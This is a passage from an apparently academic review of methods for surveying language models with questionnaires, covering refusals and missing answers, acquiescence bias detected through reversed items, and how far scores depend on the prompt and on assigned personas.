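| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
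| GLM 5.2 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hermes 3 | 37.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 54.3 | 5.8 | 32.4 |

The last column overlaps with the others. All eight models had passed a preliminary screen of 50 questions, which would have excluded any model that mostly refused. Hermes passed it and then returned malformed text in more than half of its calls, so a study that screens for refusals still needs a pilot to check whether the parser can read the replies. A higher length limit might not have helped much, because the truncated replies that Hung examined in the pilot had gone off task as well as being cut short.

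The share of valid answers also depended on the prompt format. One format offered the model options that earned points but carried a penalty, described the penalty's increasing intensity in words, and recorded the intensity at which the model stopped taking the points. It produced valid answers in 92.3 per cent of calls. Another format asked directly for an exchange rate, meaning how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another. Only 71.9 per cent of its answers were valid, and 8.6 per cent were refusals.

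These averages don't show how much refusals varied by model and type of question. Almost all of them came from Claude, so the published percentages imply that it refused at least 59 per cent of the exchange-rate questions but fewer than 8 per cent of the others, although its overall refusal rate was 18.4 per cent.

All of Claude's remaining exchange-rate answers that Hung could score were exactly zero, as were 96 per cent of Gemini's. A zero might mean that the model would not trade the outcomes, that it gave one of them no weight, or that it filled the field with a placeholder. Identical answers can't show which outcomes a model prefers. These replies were all valid under the coding scheme, so a valid-answer rate should be reported with a measure of how much the answers vary.

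Hung also had to exclude three models because the method required a complete table of scores and theirs had gaps. Of the 3,000 scores, one for each combination of model, format, outcome and repeat, 158 could not be computed from the replies. Hermes lost 30.4 per cent of its scores and Claude 10.4 per cent, which leaves about five missing for Llama, little more than 1 per cent of its 375. The study's main estimate, of how far measured preferences depend on the format, therefore describes only the five models that answered nearly everything.

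### What a refusal means

Researchers can treat a refusal as missing data, as evidence of an attitude, or as a product of the pairing between one model and one kind of question. Treating it as missing data assumes that the model has an answer it did not give. This is often plausible for a knowledge question, because the model may state the fact when asked in another way. The assumption is less obvious for an opinion question, since a model that declines to rate the licence statement may have no settled tendency to agree or disagree with it.

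A refusal could also express an attitude, or at least a policy. If a developer trained a model to stay neutral on politics, its refusals would be a stable result of that training and should depend on the subject of the question. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, provide some evidence that they do. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and found refusal rates from 0.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 20.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. When they counted only the questions that every model had answered at least once, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent, so nearly all of its refusals concerned a handful of questions. Claude's fell to 11.8 per cent. But one version of Mistral Medium 3.5 stayed at about 11 per cent, so its refusals were not concentrated on the questions that other models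 avoided.

The evidence for the pairing comes from experiments that change the form of a question. Lee and colleagues gave several personality tests to GPT-3.5 and seven small open models from 2024 or earlier. One was the Big Five Inventory, a standard set of 44 self-descriptions such as "You are talkative". On average, the models refused 53.9 per cent of the time when asked to respond in free text and 30.8 per cent when given multiple-choice options. Lee and colleagues also wrote their own test, TRAIT, which describes a situation and asks what the person in it should do. On its questions about the same five traits, refusals fell to 3.1 per cent in free text and to zero in multiple choice.

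Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Tulu 2 7B refused 100, 54.5 and 11.4 per cent of the Big Five Inventory under three prompt templates, so none of these figures alone is its refusal rate for personality questions. Lee and colleagues suspect that models refuse because they are asked to introspect, which fits the lower refusal rates when models are asked for advice instead of self-description. However, the low rates on TRAIT do not show that it recovers the answers missing from the older test, because a model can advise someone to go to a party without tending to be sociable itself.

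Hung concludes that refusal depends on the combination of model and instrument, not on the model alone. Claude's exchange-rate refusals support this, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused nothing in any format and four other models refused almost nothing. Knowing the model therefore still helps to predict refusals.

A researcher can separate the explanations by varying the subject and the format independently. The group could present the licence statement and a harmless one, such as "Public libraries should open on Sundays", each as an agreement item, a paired choice and a request for advice. If the model refuses the licence statement in all three formats but answers the library statement, it probably has a policy on the subject. If it refuses both statements in only one format, the format is the likelier cause. Until someone has run this test, "the model refused 18 per cent of these calls" is a safer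 finding than "the model is neutral on regulation". Recording each refusal as a 3, the middle of the scale, would be worse than either, because it assigns the model a moderate opinion it never gave.

### Readable answers and understanding

Some early studies drew much stronger conclusions from a valid answer. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 models 693 statements from 39 psychological instruments and asked for a one-word answer such as "Yes" or "No". They defined a model's "comprehensibility" as the share of replies whose first token was one of the permitted answers. This share measures only the form of the reply, although the name suggests that the model understood the question.

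In their results, adding a single space after the final colon of the prompt cut Falcon-7B's score from 1.0 to 0.0. Llama 2 13B scored 1.00 when the colon was followed by a line break, 0.00 with one space and 0.97 with two. These swings are more likely to come from how the software divides text into tokens than from changes in the models' grasp of several hundred statements. Many models store a word together with the space before it, so a prompt that already ends in a space makes the usual first token of the answer unlikely.

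High scores are just as misleading. The small model BLOOMZ-1B1 gave a valid answer every time, under every prompt variation. But when Shu and colleagues reversed the meaning of the statements, the model seldom reversed its answers, and they concluded that it was giving uniform answers regardless of the prompt. An unreadable reply may also contain a good answer, as with the Gemma replies that failed a first-token readout because they began with the word "Answer:". Shu and colleagues' score measures format compliance, which is useful for checking whether a prompt works before the survey starts. A test of understanding has to change the question's meaning and check that the answer changes with it.

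### Missing not at random

Whether non-answers distort a result depends on why they occur. Let $y$ be the answer that a call would have given, $x$ everything the researcher knows about the call, such as the model, statement and prompt, and $R$ an indicator that is 1 for a valid answer. If $P(R=1)$ is the same for every call, the answers are *missing completely at random*, and their absence costs only precision. If the probability varies with $x$ but not with $y$ once $x$ is known, they are *missing at random*, and the researcher can correct for the gaps by comparing like with like. Answers are *missing not at random* if

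$$P(R=1 \mid x, y) \neq P(R=1 \mid x),$$

that is, if the chance of getting an answer still depends on what the answer would have been. A model might readily express mild support for regulation, for example, but decline whenever it would otherwise have expressed strong opposition. The valid answers would then overstate its support, and 2,000 calls would repeat the error more precisely than 200.

The definition is harder to apply to a model than to a person. A person who skips a question may still have an opinion about it. For a model, the closest equivalent to the missing answer is the one it would choose if a prompt or restricted decoding prevented refusal, but preventing refusal can change which answer it chooses. Researchers can rarely observe $y$, so they usually have to judge the risk from indirect signs.

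Hung describes the gaps in the preference data as not missing at random, because they all came from three models and had two main causes, the length limit and the constant exchange rates. This shows only that the data are not missing *completely* at random. Whether an answer is missing may depend on the model, which the researcher knows, and not on what the answer would have been. The pattern is still a good reason to suspect that missingness also depends on the answers themselves, and it rules out treating the five complete models as a random sample of the eight.

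Ferrara's experiment shows how a finding can arise because unreadable replies are more common in some conditions than in others. Ferrara made a targeted change to a model's internal computation in some trials, a random disturbance in others, and no change in sham trials. Each time, the model had to report in a fixed format whether it had detected an alteration. In one set of tests on three models, 11.1 per cent of replies were unreadable after a sham, 14.1 per cent after a random disturbance and 14.4 per cent after a targeted change. Both rates after an alteration were about three points above the sham rate, so unreadable replies were related to the condition that the models had to detect.

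Ferrara scored the reports with $d'$, a standard measure of how well a respondent tells two conditions apart, where 0 means no better than chance. When Ferrara left out every pair of trials with an unreadable reply, $d'$ was 0.022 (95 per cent interval 0.000 to 0.046). Counting unreadable replies as reports of no change lowered it to −0.061 (95 per cent interval −0.103 to −0.022). In a larger set of 11,216 complete pairs, the same change of rule lowered the estimate from 0.004 to −0.122. Depending on the rule, a researcher who tried only one could have claimed a slight ability to detect changes or the reverse, and Ferrara accepts neither claim.

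Filling gaps with zeros can inflate a model's measured ability, depending on how the model responds when its replies are readable. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, produced only ten complete pairs, and its reports did not distinguish the conditions at all. Counting its unreadable replies as zeros raised $d'$ to 0.83, which looks like a substantial ability but came almost entirely from unequal parse failures. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the zeros changed almost nothing, presumably because that model reported no change on practically every trial anyway.

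Deleting whole questions creates a similar risk. To compare all ten models on the same material, Wightman and colleagues removed eight questions that at least one model had refused on every call. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, and four were among those that human respondents most often left blank. The deletion made the comparison between models fair but left fewer controversial questions in it. On a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with Europeans' answers, it lowered the score of one version of Mistral Medium 3.5 from 0.614 to 0.584, while Claude Opus 4.7's stayed at about 0.745. The gap between the two therefore widened by about a fifth because of questions that other models would not answer. Publishing both sets of scores, as Wightman and colleagues did, lets readers see this effect.

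### Bounds for the invented survey

When nobody knows why answers are missing, the safest calculation tries the most extreme possibilities. The 140 valid answers in the invented survey average 3.9. If the 60 missing answers had an average of $m$, the mean over all 200 calls would be

$$\frac{140 \times 3.9 + 60m}{200} = 2.73 + 0.3m.$$

After recoding, every answer lies between 1 and 5. Replacing all the missing answers with 1s gives a mean of 3.03, and replacing them with 5s gives 4.23. The true mean must lie in this range, whatever caused the answers to be missing. The range is 1.2 points wide, and its width depends only on the share of missing answers, so making more calls with the same valid-answer rate would not narrow it.

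Even the lower bound is above the neutral point of 3, so the missing answers alone could not turn support into opposition. But the margin is very thin, and with three fewer valid answers and the same average, the lower bound would fall to 2.99. The bounds also depend on taking the 140 recorded answers at face value, although the model may not have chosen them for their content.

Missing answers are a bigger problem when comparing models. Suppose a second model answers every call and averages 3.5. It appears to support regulation less than the first model, which averaged 3.9, but the first model's average could be anywhere from 3.03 to 4.23 depending on its missing answers. We can't tell which model supports regulation more without an assumption about those answers. Statistical models of refusal rely on such assumptions, and the accuracy of their results depends on how accurate the assumptions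 are.

The codes allow a more informative result. In a description of default behaviour, the 36 refusals count as data, which leaves 164 calls, 24 of them without an answer. The group can then report that the model refused 18 per cent of calls and that its mean on the rest lies between 3.48 and 4.06. Raising the length limit and repairing the parser would be worthwhile, because recovering the five cut-off and three malformed replies would narrow the range from 0.59 to 0.39 points.

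## Using reversed items to test whether answers follow content

A model can return an allowed number every time even if the content of the statements doesn't affect its answers. Researchers test for this with statements that have opposite meanings. For example, personality inventories measure neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood, with items such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Agreement indicates more neuroticism on the first item and less on the second, so an anxious respondent should agree with only the first and a calm one with only the second. If a model answers 4 to both, the two answers cancel out as evidence about neuroticism, and a habit of choosing high numbers would explain both.

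One such pair is weak evidence, because a person can worry a lot and still stay calm in a crisis. Better evidence comes from separately averaging the answers to many *forward* items, on which agreement indicates more of the construct, and many reverse-keyed ones. If both averages are well above the midpoint, the cause is probably a *response bias*, a tendency to favour an end of the scale, a label or a position regardless of content. Psychologists call the tendency to agree acquiescence.

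Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a fifty-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They recoded the reversed items and subtracted their mean from the mean of the forward items. The difference should be about zero for a consistent respondent and 4 for one that always answers 5. In a sample of about a million people, the difference averaged close to zero. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, higher than for 89 per cent of the people, and 1.5 for the other two models.

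Some human questionnaires include a check of this kind. The MMPI, a clinical personality inventory, has a scale that detects indiscriminate "true" answers. *MindShift* (2025) gave the MMPI to language models and used this scale to rule out Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered affirmatively 96 per cent of the time.

### Swapping labels in choice tasks

The same idea works for choices. Suppose a model must choose between £50 for certain, labelled A, and a coin toss for £110 or nothing, labelled B. A second version of the question swaps the labels. A risk-seeking model will choose B in the first version and A in the second, while a model biased towards the label B will choose B in both. If a model chooses B in 80 per cent of calls in the first version and 40 per cent in the second, it chooses the coin toss in 80 and 60 per cent of calls respectively. Averaged over the two versions, it chooses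 the coin toss 70 per cent of the time and the label B 60 per cent of the time, which is 10 points more often than a model with no label bias would choose B.

If A always comes first, researchers can't tell from this swap whether the model favours the label B or the second position. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of 59 model versions, separated the two effects by moving arbitrary labels such as ZK and RV around a list. Grok 3 always chose the first option, so counting its choices by label would have shown only which label came first. In the lottery example, researchers would also need to print B before A in half of the calls.

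Reversed questions can also change a study's conclusion. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five models in several wordings, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. For the "disagree" wording, this conclusion depends on comparing the number of noes with how often the models chose the second option, such as "void", when a neutral question offered both options. But answering no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the noes should be compared with the first option, "valid".

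The two wordings can instead serve as a forward and a reversed item. A consistent model's rates of "yes" should then add up to 100 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B answered yes to 67 per cent of the "agree" questions and 59 per cent of the "disagree" questions, a total of 126. The total was between 120 and 130 for four of the models and 98 for GPT-4o. Braun's counts suggest that four models leaned towards "yes" by an average of 10 to 15 points per wording and that GPT-4o hardly leaned either way. Some of the excess may come from confusion about the word "disagree" rather than a tendency to say yes.

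### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues express the logic of reversed items as an equation. The answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $b_i$ is its response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The keying $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward item and $-1$ for a reversed one. The trait therefore moves the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Averaged over many items, the errors roughly cancel, and the forward mean $F_i$ and reversed mean $R_i$ are

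$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives the two estimates

$$\hat{\theta}_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i - R_i), \qquad \hat{b}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i + R_i) - m.$$

Suppose the 70 valid answers to forward items in the invented survey of support for AI regulation average 4.4 and the 70 answers to reversed items average 2.6 before recoding. The trait estimate is 3 + ½(4.4 − 2.6) = 3.9, the same as the survey's overall score. The bias estimate is ½(4.4 + 2.6) − 3 = 0.5, so the model's answers are about half a point higher than they would be if they reflected only its position on regulation.

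The overall score is free of this bias only because the survey has equal numbers of valid answers to forward and reversed items. If a share $p$ of the answers are to reversed items, the expected score is $\theta + (1-2p)b$. The model would score 4.4 on forward items alone, close to strong support, and 3.4 on reversed items alone, not far above neutral. With fifteen forward and five reversed items, it would score 4.15. Uneven refusals can have the same effect. If the two means stayed the same but there were 90 valid forward answers and 50 valid reversed ones, the average of all the recoded answers would be 4.04. Researchers should therefore calculate the two means separately before combining them.

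The estimate of 0.5 also assumes that the two sets of statements are equally easy to agree with. If the forward statements are mild and the reversed ones are extreme in the other direction, the model could agree more with the forward ones without any bias. The invented survey can't rule this out, but the group could check by asking people to answer the same twenty statements. If their average bias were also about 0.5, the wording would be the more likely cause.

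The bias must also be equally strong on both kinds of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a study of human personality scales, calls this assumption improbable but still describes balanced scales as necessary for separating content from agreement. If the bias were 0.4 points stronger on forward items than on reversed ones, the trait estimate would be 0.2 points too high.

### Comparing 56 models with 20,993 people

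The two estimates can be calculated for a single model. To find out whether differences between models come from trait or bias, researchers need many models. If trait varies between respondents with variance $\sigma_\theta^2$ and bias varies independently with variance $\sigma_b^2$, the forward and reversed means have the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2.$$

A negative covariance means that respondents differ more in trait, and a positive one means that they differ more in bias. With enough items to make random error negligible, each mean has variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, so the correlation between them is

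$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}.$$

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the *bias share*, the proportion of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary. The models completed a 300-item inventory of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), along with questionnaires and choice tasks about risk. These made up 29 instruments, counting each scale or task separately. The researchers compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the personality inventory and 1,507 who had taken the risk tests.

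On neuroticism, the correlation between forward and reversed means was −0.82 in people and +0.68 across the models. People who agreed more with "I worry about things" tended to agree less with "I keep my cool", whereas models that agreed more with one also tended to agree more with the other. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models but only 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, the correlations imply a bias share of about 78 to 87 per cent.

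Some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so a common tendency to please the user by agreeing cannot be the main explanation. A model's bias was fairly stable within one type of test but less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks, so a correction estimated on a personality questionnaire may not work for a set of lotteries.

Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their median bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also found that all 56 models were more biased than the average of all the people. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because averaging thousands of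 people cancels out individual biases in opposite directions.

### How bias alone can produce a high alpha

Many studies support their scores with *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of internal consistency. For $n$ items whose answers, after recoding, have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, it can be written as

$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}.$$

An alpha above about 0.7 usually counts as acceptable. A high alpha shows that answers to the items are correlated, but response bias can also cause this correlation.

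Ten forward items can produce a high alpha even when the models do not differ at all in the trait. If differences in bias contribute 0.6 of the variance of each answer and random error contributes 0.4, every pair of items has a correlation of 0.6, and alpha is 6/6.4, or 0.94. A researcher could easily mistake this for an excellent measurement of the trait.

If five of the ten items are reversed, recoding changes the sign of the bias on those five. The 20 pairs of items with the same keying still correlate at 0.6, but the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate at −0.6. The average correlation drops to −0.07 and alpha to −1.67. A negative alpha is a sign that the recoded items contradict one another, and it cannot be interpreted as a proportion of variance.

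Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one choice task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items in models, compared with −0.41 in people. The share of reversed items therefore predicted a model's apparent reliability almost entirely. People's answers on balanced instruments were still consistent with each other, as one would expect if a trait were driving them.

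Even when an inventory has equal numbers of forward and reversed items, alpha measures reliability only if one common trait links the items, so researchers need to test that structure before interpreting alpha. Sühr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play invented characters and answer the BFI-2, which is balanced in this way. Alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, but the five-trait structure found in people fitted the models' answers badly.

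Studies of people also show the need to model agreement bias at the level of individual items. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* found that equal numbers of forward and reversed items offset agreement bias in the total scores, but a statistical model of the individual items fitted much better with a separate factor for this bias. In *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, accounting for agreement bias was enough to show that a short German scale measured one trait.

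### Why a large bias share does not rule out traits

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be large because bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little. Suppose bias has the same standard deviation, 0.2 points, in two groups. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the bias share is 10 per cent in the first and 80 per cent in the second. Companies train their chat models for similar purposes, so the models may well differ less in character than people do.

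For the same reason, a bias share of 90 per cent describes the differences between models, not how much of each answer is determined by bias. If every model had the same high level of agreeableness, all the differences between them could come from bias even though each model's answers still followed content.

Two results from Meyer and colleagues suggest that small trait differences are not the whole explanation. The open models' biases were larger than people's in absolute terms, and the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint. If all the models shared a strong character, or a habit of giving flattering answers (which this test counts as part of the trait), their estimates would have clustered further from the midpoint on at least some traits.

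The strength of a bias may also depend on the question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented choices between investments in two mirrored layouts and recorded how often a model chose the same position in both. Models never did this in the 1,260 comparisons where one option offered a better combination of risk and return. They sometimes did it when a higher return came with more risk, and did it most often when the two options were about equally attractive. The average strength of preference, measured in log-odds after correcting for position, was 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 in the three cases. A bias of 2 towards the first position would override an opposing preference of 1.8 but not one of 6.1. A model that follows position on trivial questions may therefore follow content when it has a strong preference. Meyer and colleagues' equation leaves this out because it assigns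 each respondent one fixed bias.

Stable differences between models can also appear in other material. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how emotionally arousing or how moral they are. Every model rated every word five times on each quality. This crossed design let the researchers separate four sources of variation: how the models rate a word in common, a model's tendency to give high or low ratings overall, how a model's rating of a particular word differs beyond that tendency, and noise.

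A model's particular views accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for association with a gender. Its deviations on one quality were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the others than from those of other models. Some differences between models therefore remain after removing a general tendency towards high or low numbers. However, rating words is very different from holding an attitude, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict other behaviour. Their result weakens the claim that models have no stable individual tendencies, but it does not show that the personality scores are valid.

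### Negation, temperature and the panel of models

Many reversed items contain a negation. A model that overlooks it will answer the item as if it were a forward one, and the calculation will count the mistake as bias. To check for this, Meyer and colleagues repeated the personality analysis without the negated reversed items. The correlations between forward and reversed means changed by no more than 0.08, so misread negations explain little of the result.

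Research on people gives further reasons for caution. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a guide to questionnaire design, warns that a negated statement is not the exact opposite of the original and can make one trait look like two. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversing items is almost never a good way to deal with response bias in people. The case for reversed items is stronger with language models, because their response bias is large enough to hide the trait being measured. But researchers should write a reversed item as a positive statement of the opposite view, such as "Companies should be free to release AI models", rather than just insert "not".

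The main results also come from answers at temperature zero, which can make a slight preference look like a strong one. A model that gives "4" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.40 will answer 4 every time. To check this, Meyer and colleagues also read the open models' token probabilities directly. They varied the order of the options and whether the model could see earlier items, for ten conditions in all. In every condition, internal consistency fell steeply as the share of reversed items rose, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Temperature zero therefore does not explain the result for open models, but the researchers tested the proprietary ones only in the standard condition.

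Counting related models as separate respondents probably makes the published intervals too narrow. The panel also consisted mainly of small open models, half of them with no more than 7.5 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were too few to estimate their bias share separately. The correlation between their forward and reversed means was positive but weaker than in the open models, so the 81 to 90 per cent figure should not be applied to proprietary models.

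### Consistent answers from models with personas

The August 2026 audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, in which models played Lithuanian employees, seems to contradict these findings. As a check, the researchers compared answers to forward and reversed items about organisational change. These should correlate negatively if answers follow content, and they did in all 31 models. The correlation averaged −0.52 and was weakest for GPT-5.4 mini, at −0.08.

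Much of the contradiction disappears once one looks at what varied. Meyer and colleagues compared different models in their default state, whereas the audit compared different personas played by the same model. A bias that stays the same for every persona cannot affect a correlation within one model, however large it is. The invented survey shows this if the group gives its model two personas:

| Prompt | Forward mean | Reversed mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
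|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Undecided voter | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Company founder who distrusts government | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The forward and reversed means have a perfect negative correlation, even though the model's answers are half a point too high in every row. This happens because the personas produce large differences in the trait and the bias is constant.

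Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also measured agreement bias directly, by averaging forward and reversed items without recoding them. Across 37 models, it was only 0.24 human standard deviations above the human level, ranging from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. A constant bias is therefore not the full explanation, and these models seem to have had less bias as well as more variation in the trait.

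The audit used newer and often larger models, and it presented all 68 items in a single call, so the model could keep its answers consistent. But showing earlier items to Meyer and colleagues' open models did not remove the problem. When Sühr and colleagues gave personas to three older models, only GPT-4 distinguished forward from reversed items, and only to a limited extent. The most likely explanation is that newer models can follow the content of an item when the prompt gives them a clear position to express.

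That position came largely from the prompt. On the reversed item "I don't like changes", the personas' answers correlated strongly with one field in the profile, how relevant the person had found the changes at work (average correlation −0.72), but hardly at all with the real person's answer to the same item (0.05). Consistency with a description in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has an attitude of its own in its default state.

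One experiment could settle most of the remaining disagreement. Researchers would give the same recent models the same balanced items with and without personas, both in one call and in separate calls, and estimate each model's trait and bias in each condition. If personas only add variation in trait, adding them will turn the correlation within each model negative but leave its bias unchanged. If newer models follow content better in general, their bias will be small even without a persona. If bias is small only because the models see the items together, it will return when each item is sent in a separate call.

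## Measuring how far scores depend on the prompt and the instrument

Reversed items test whether a model's answers follow the content of the statements, but not whether they depend on the rest of the prompt. The same model might answer differently if the options had letters instead of numbers, or if the questions came in another format. The size of any such shift has to be compared with the differences between the respondents under study. A shift of 0.8 points on a five-point scale matters little when respondents differ by three points, but a great deal when they differ by 0.3.

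A *crossed design* measures both in one experiment. The researcher varies something that should change the answer and something that should not, and tests every combination. Suppose a model rates the statement about licences for powerful AI models as two personas and with two sets of labels. With the letters converted to numbers, the average answers are:

| Persona | Labels 1–5 | Labels A–E |
|---|---|---|
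| Campaigner for AI regulation | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Company founder who distrusts government | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The overall mean is 3. The persona averages, 4 and 2, are each 1 point from it, and the label averages, 3.4 and 2.6, are each 0.4 points from it. Squaring these distances and adding them up over the four cells gives 4 for the persona and 0.64 for the labels. These sum to 4.64, the total squared distance of the four answers from the mean, so the persona explains 86 per cent of the variation and the labels explain 14 per cent.

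The effects add up exactly because the letters lower both personas' answers by the same amount. Suppose instead that the campaigner averages 4 with numbers and 2 with letters, while the founder does the opposite. Each persona then averages 3, and so does each set of labels. All the variation comes from the *interaction*, the part of an answer that depends on a particular combination. An experiment that used only numbers would show a clear difference between the personas, but not that letters reverse it.

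### Five personas and 625 equivalent prompts

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) applied a crossed design to personality tests. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The persona was the part of the prompt that should change the answers. The researchers took five personas from a public collection of synthetic profiles, including a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and late-night coding.

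They then prepared five versions of each of four other parts of the prompt: the wording of the persona, the instruction, the wording of the item ("Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say", for example) and the option symbols (such as 1–5, A–E or x1–x5). Switching between versions should make no difference. Combining the versions gives 625 equivalent prompts for each persona and item, or 3,125 per item across all five personas.

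For every prompt, the researchers read the probabilities of the five options at the answer position and rescaled them to sum to one. They compared prompts with the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, counting both the amount moved and the number of steps. Suppose the first prompt makes a model answer 4 every time. If a second prompt leads to 4 half the time and 5 half the time, half of the probability has moved one step, and the distance is 0.5. If the second prompt leads to 4 half the time and 1 half the time, the same amount has moved three steps, and the distance is 1.5. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would treat these two changes as equal. On a five-point scale the distance is

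$$W_1(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|,$$

where $F_P(k)$ is the probability of an answer of $k$ or lower under the first prompt and $F_Q(k)$ is the same for the second.

On the Big Five Inventory, switching between two equivalent prompts moved a model's answers by an average of between 0.50 steps on the answer scale, for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3, and 1.05 steps, for the smallest Qwen3.

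To compare these changes with the effect of the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation each component explains. For a component $k$, this share is

$$R^2_k=\frac{SS_{\text{total}}-SS_{\text{within }k}}{SS_{\text{total}}},$$

where $SS_{\text{total}}$ measures the squared distances among all 3,125 prompts and $SS_{\text{within }k}$ measures those that remain among prompts with the same version of $k$. The *artifact share of explained variation* adds up the shares of the four components that should not matter, $R^2_{\text{art}}$, and compares the sum with the persona's share:

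$$\text{artifact share}=\frac{R^2_{\text{art}}}{R^2_{\text{art}}+R^2_{\text{persona}}}.$$

If the persona explained 20 per cent of the variation and the other four components together explained 30 per cent, the artifact share would be 60 per cent. This measure leaves out the remaining half of the variation, which would come from interactions.

For most models, the artifact share exceeded 50 per cent on most items of the Big Five Inventory. The persona explained almost nothing in the smallest models and more in the larger ones, but even at 14 billion parameters the artifact share exceeded 50 per cent for some items. Artifact shares were higher on the Short Dark Triad, where the median item had a share of 80 to 100 per cent in most models. Changing the instructions or option symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. Qwen models were especially sensitive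 to the instructions, and Llama models to the symbols.

These results measure how well small models play an assigned persona, not how stable a model's default answers are. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may also have been too weak a guide to the expected answers. A description of someone's hobbies gives a model little basis for deciding how rude or manipulative that person is. The rewordings were also not all strictly equivalent. One version of the photographer's profile added financial struggles and a commitment to human connection above all else. This probably matters little, because persona wording was one of the least influential components.

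The researchers also turned reasoning off and relied on first-token probabilities, which can disagree with a model's written answer. Most of the models put 10 to 15 per cent of their probability on tokens outside the five options, and the two larger Ministral models put more than 30 per cent there. But a failure to follow the format cannot explain the sensitivity of Qwen3-8B, which put only 0.1 per cent outside the options and had an average distance of 0.63.

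### Stronger personas, smaller prompt effects

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, found nearly the opposite with seven larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. They assigned personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, added a condition with no persona, and had each model rate its own symptoms on a scale from 0 to 36. The persona explained 92.3 per cent of the variance in these ratings, while the choice among three equivalent descriptions of it explained 0.5 per cent.

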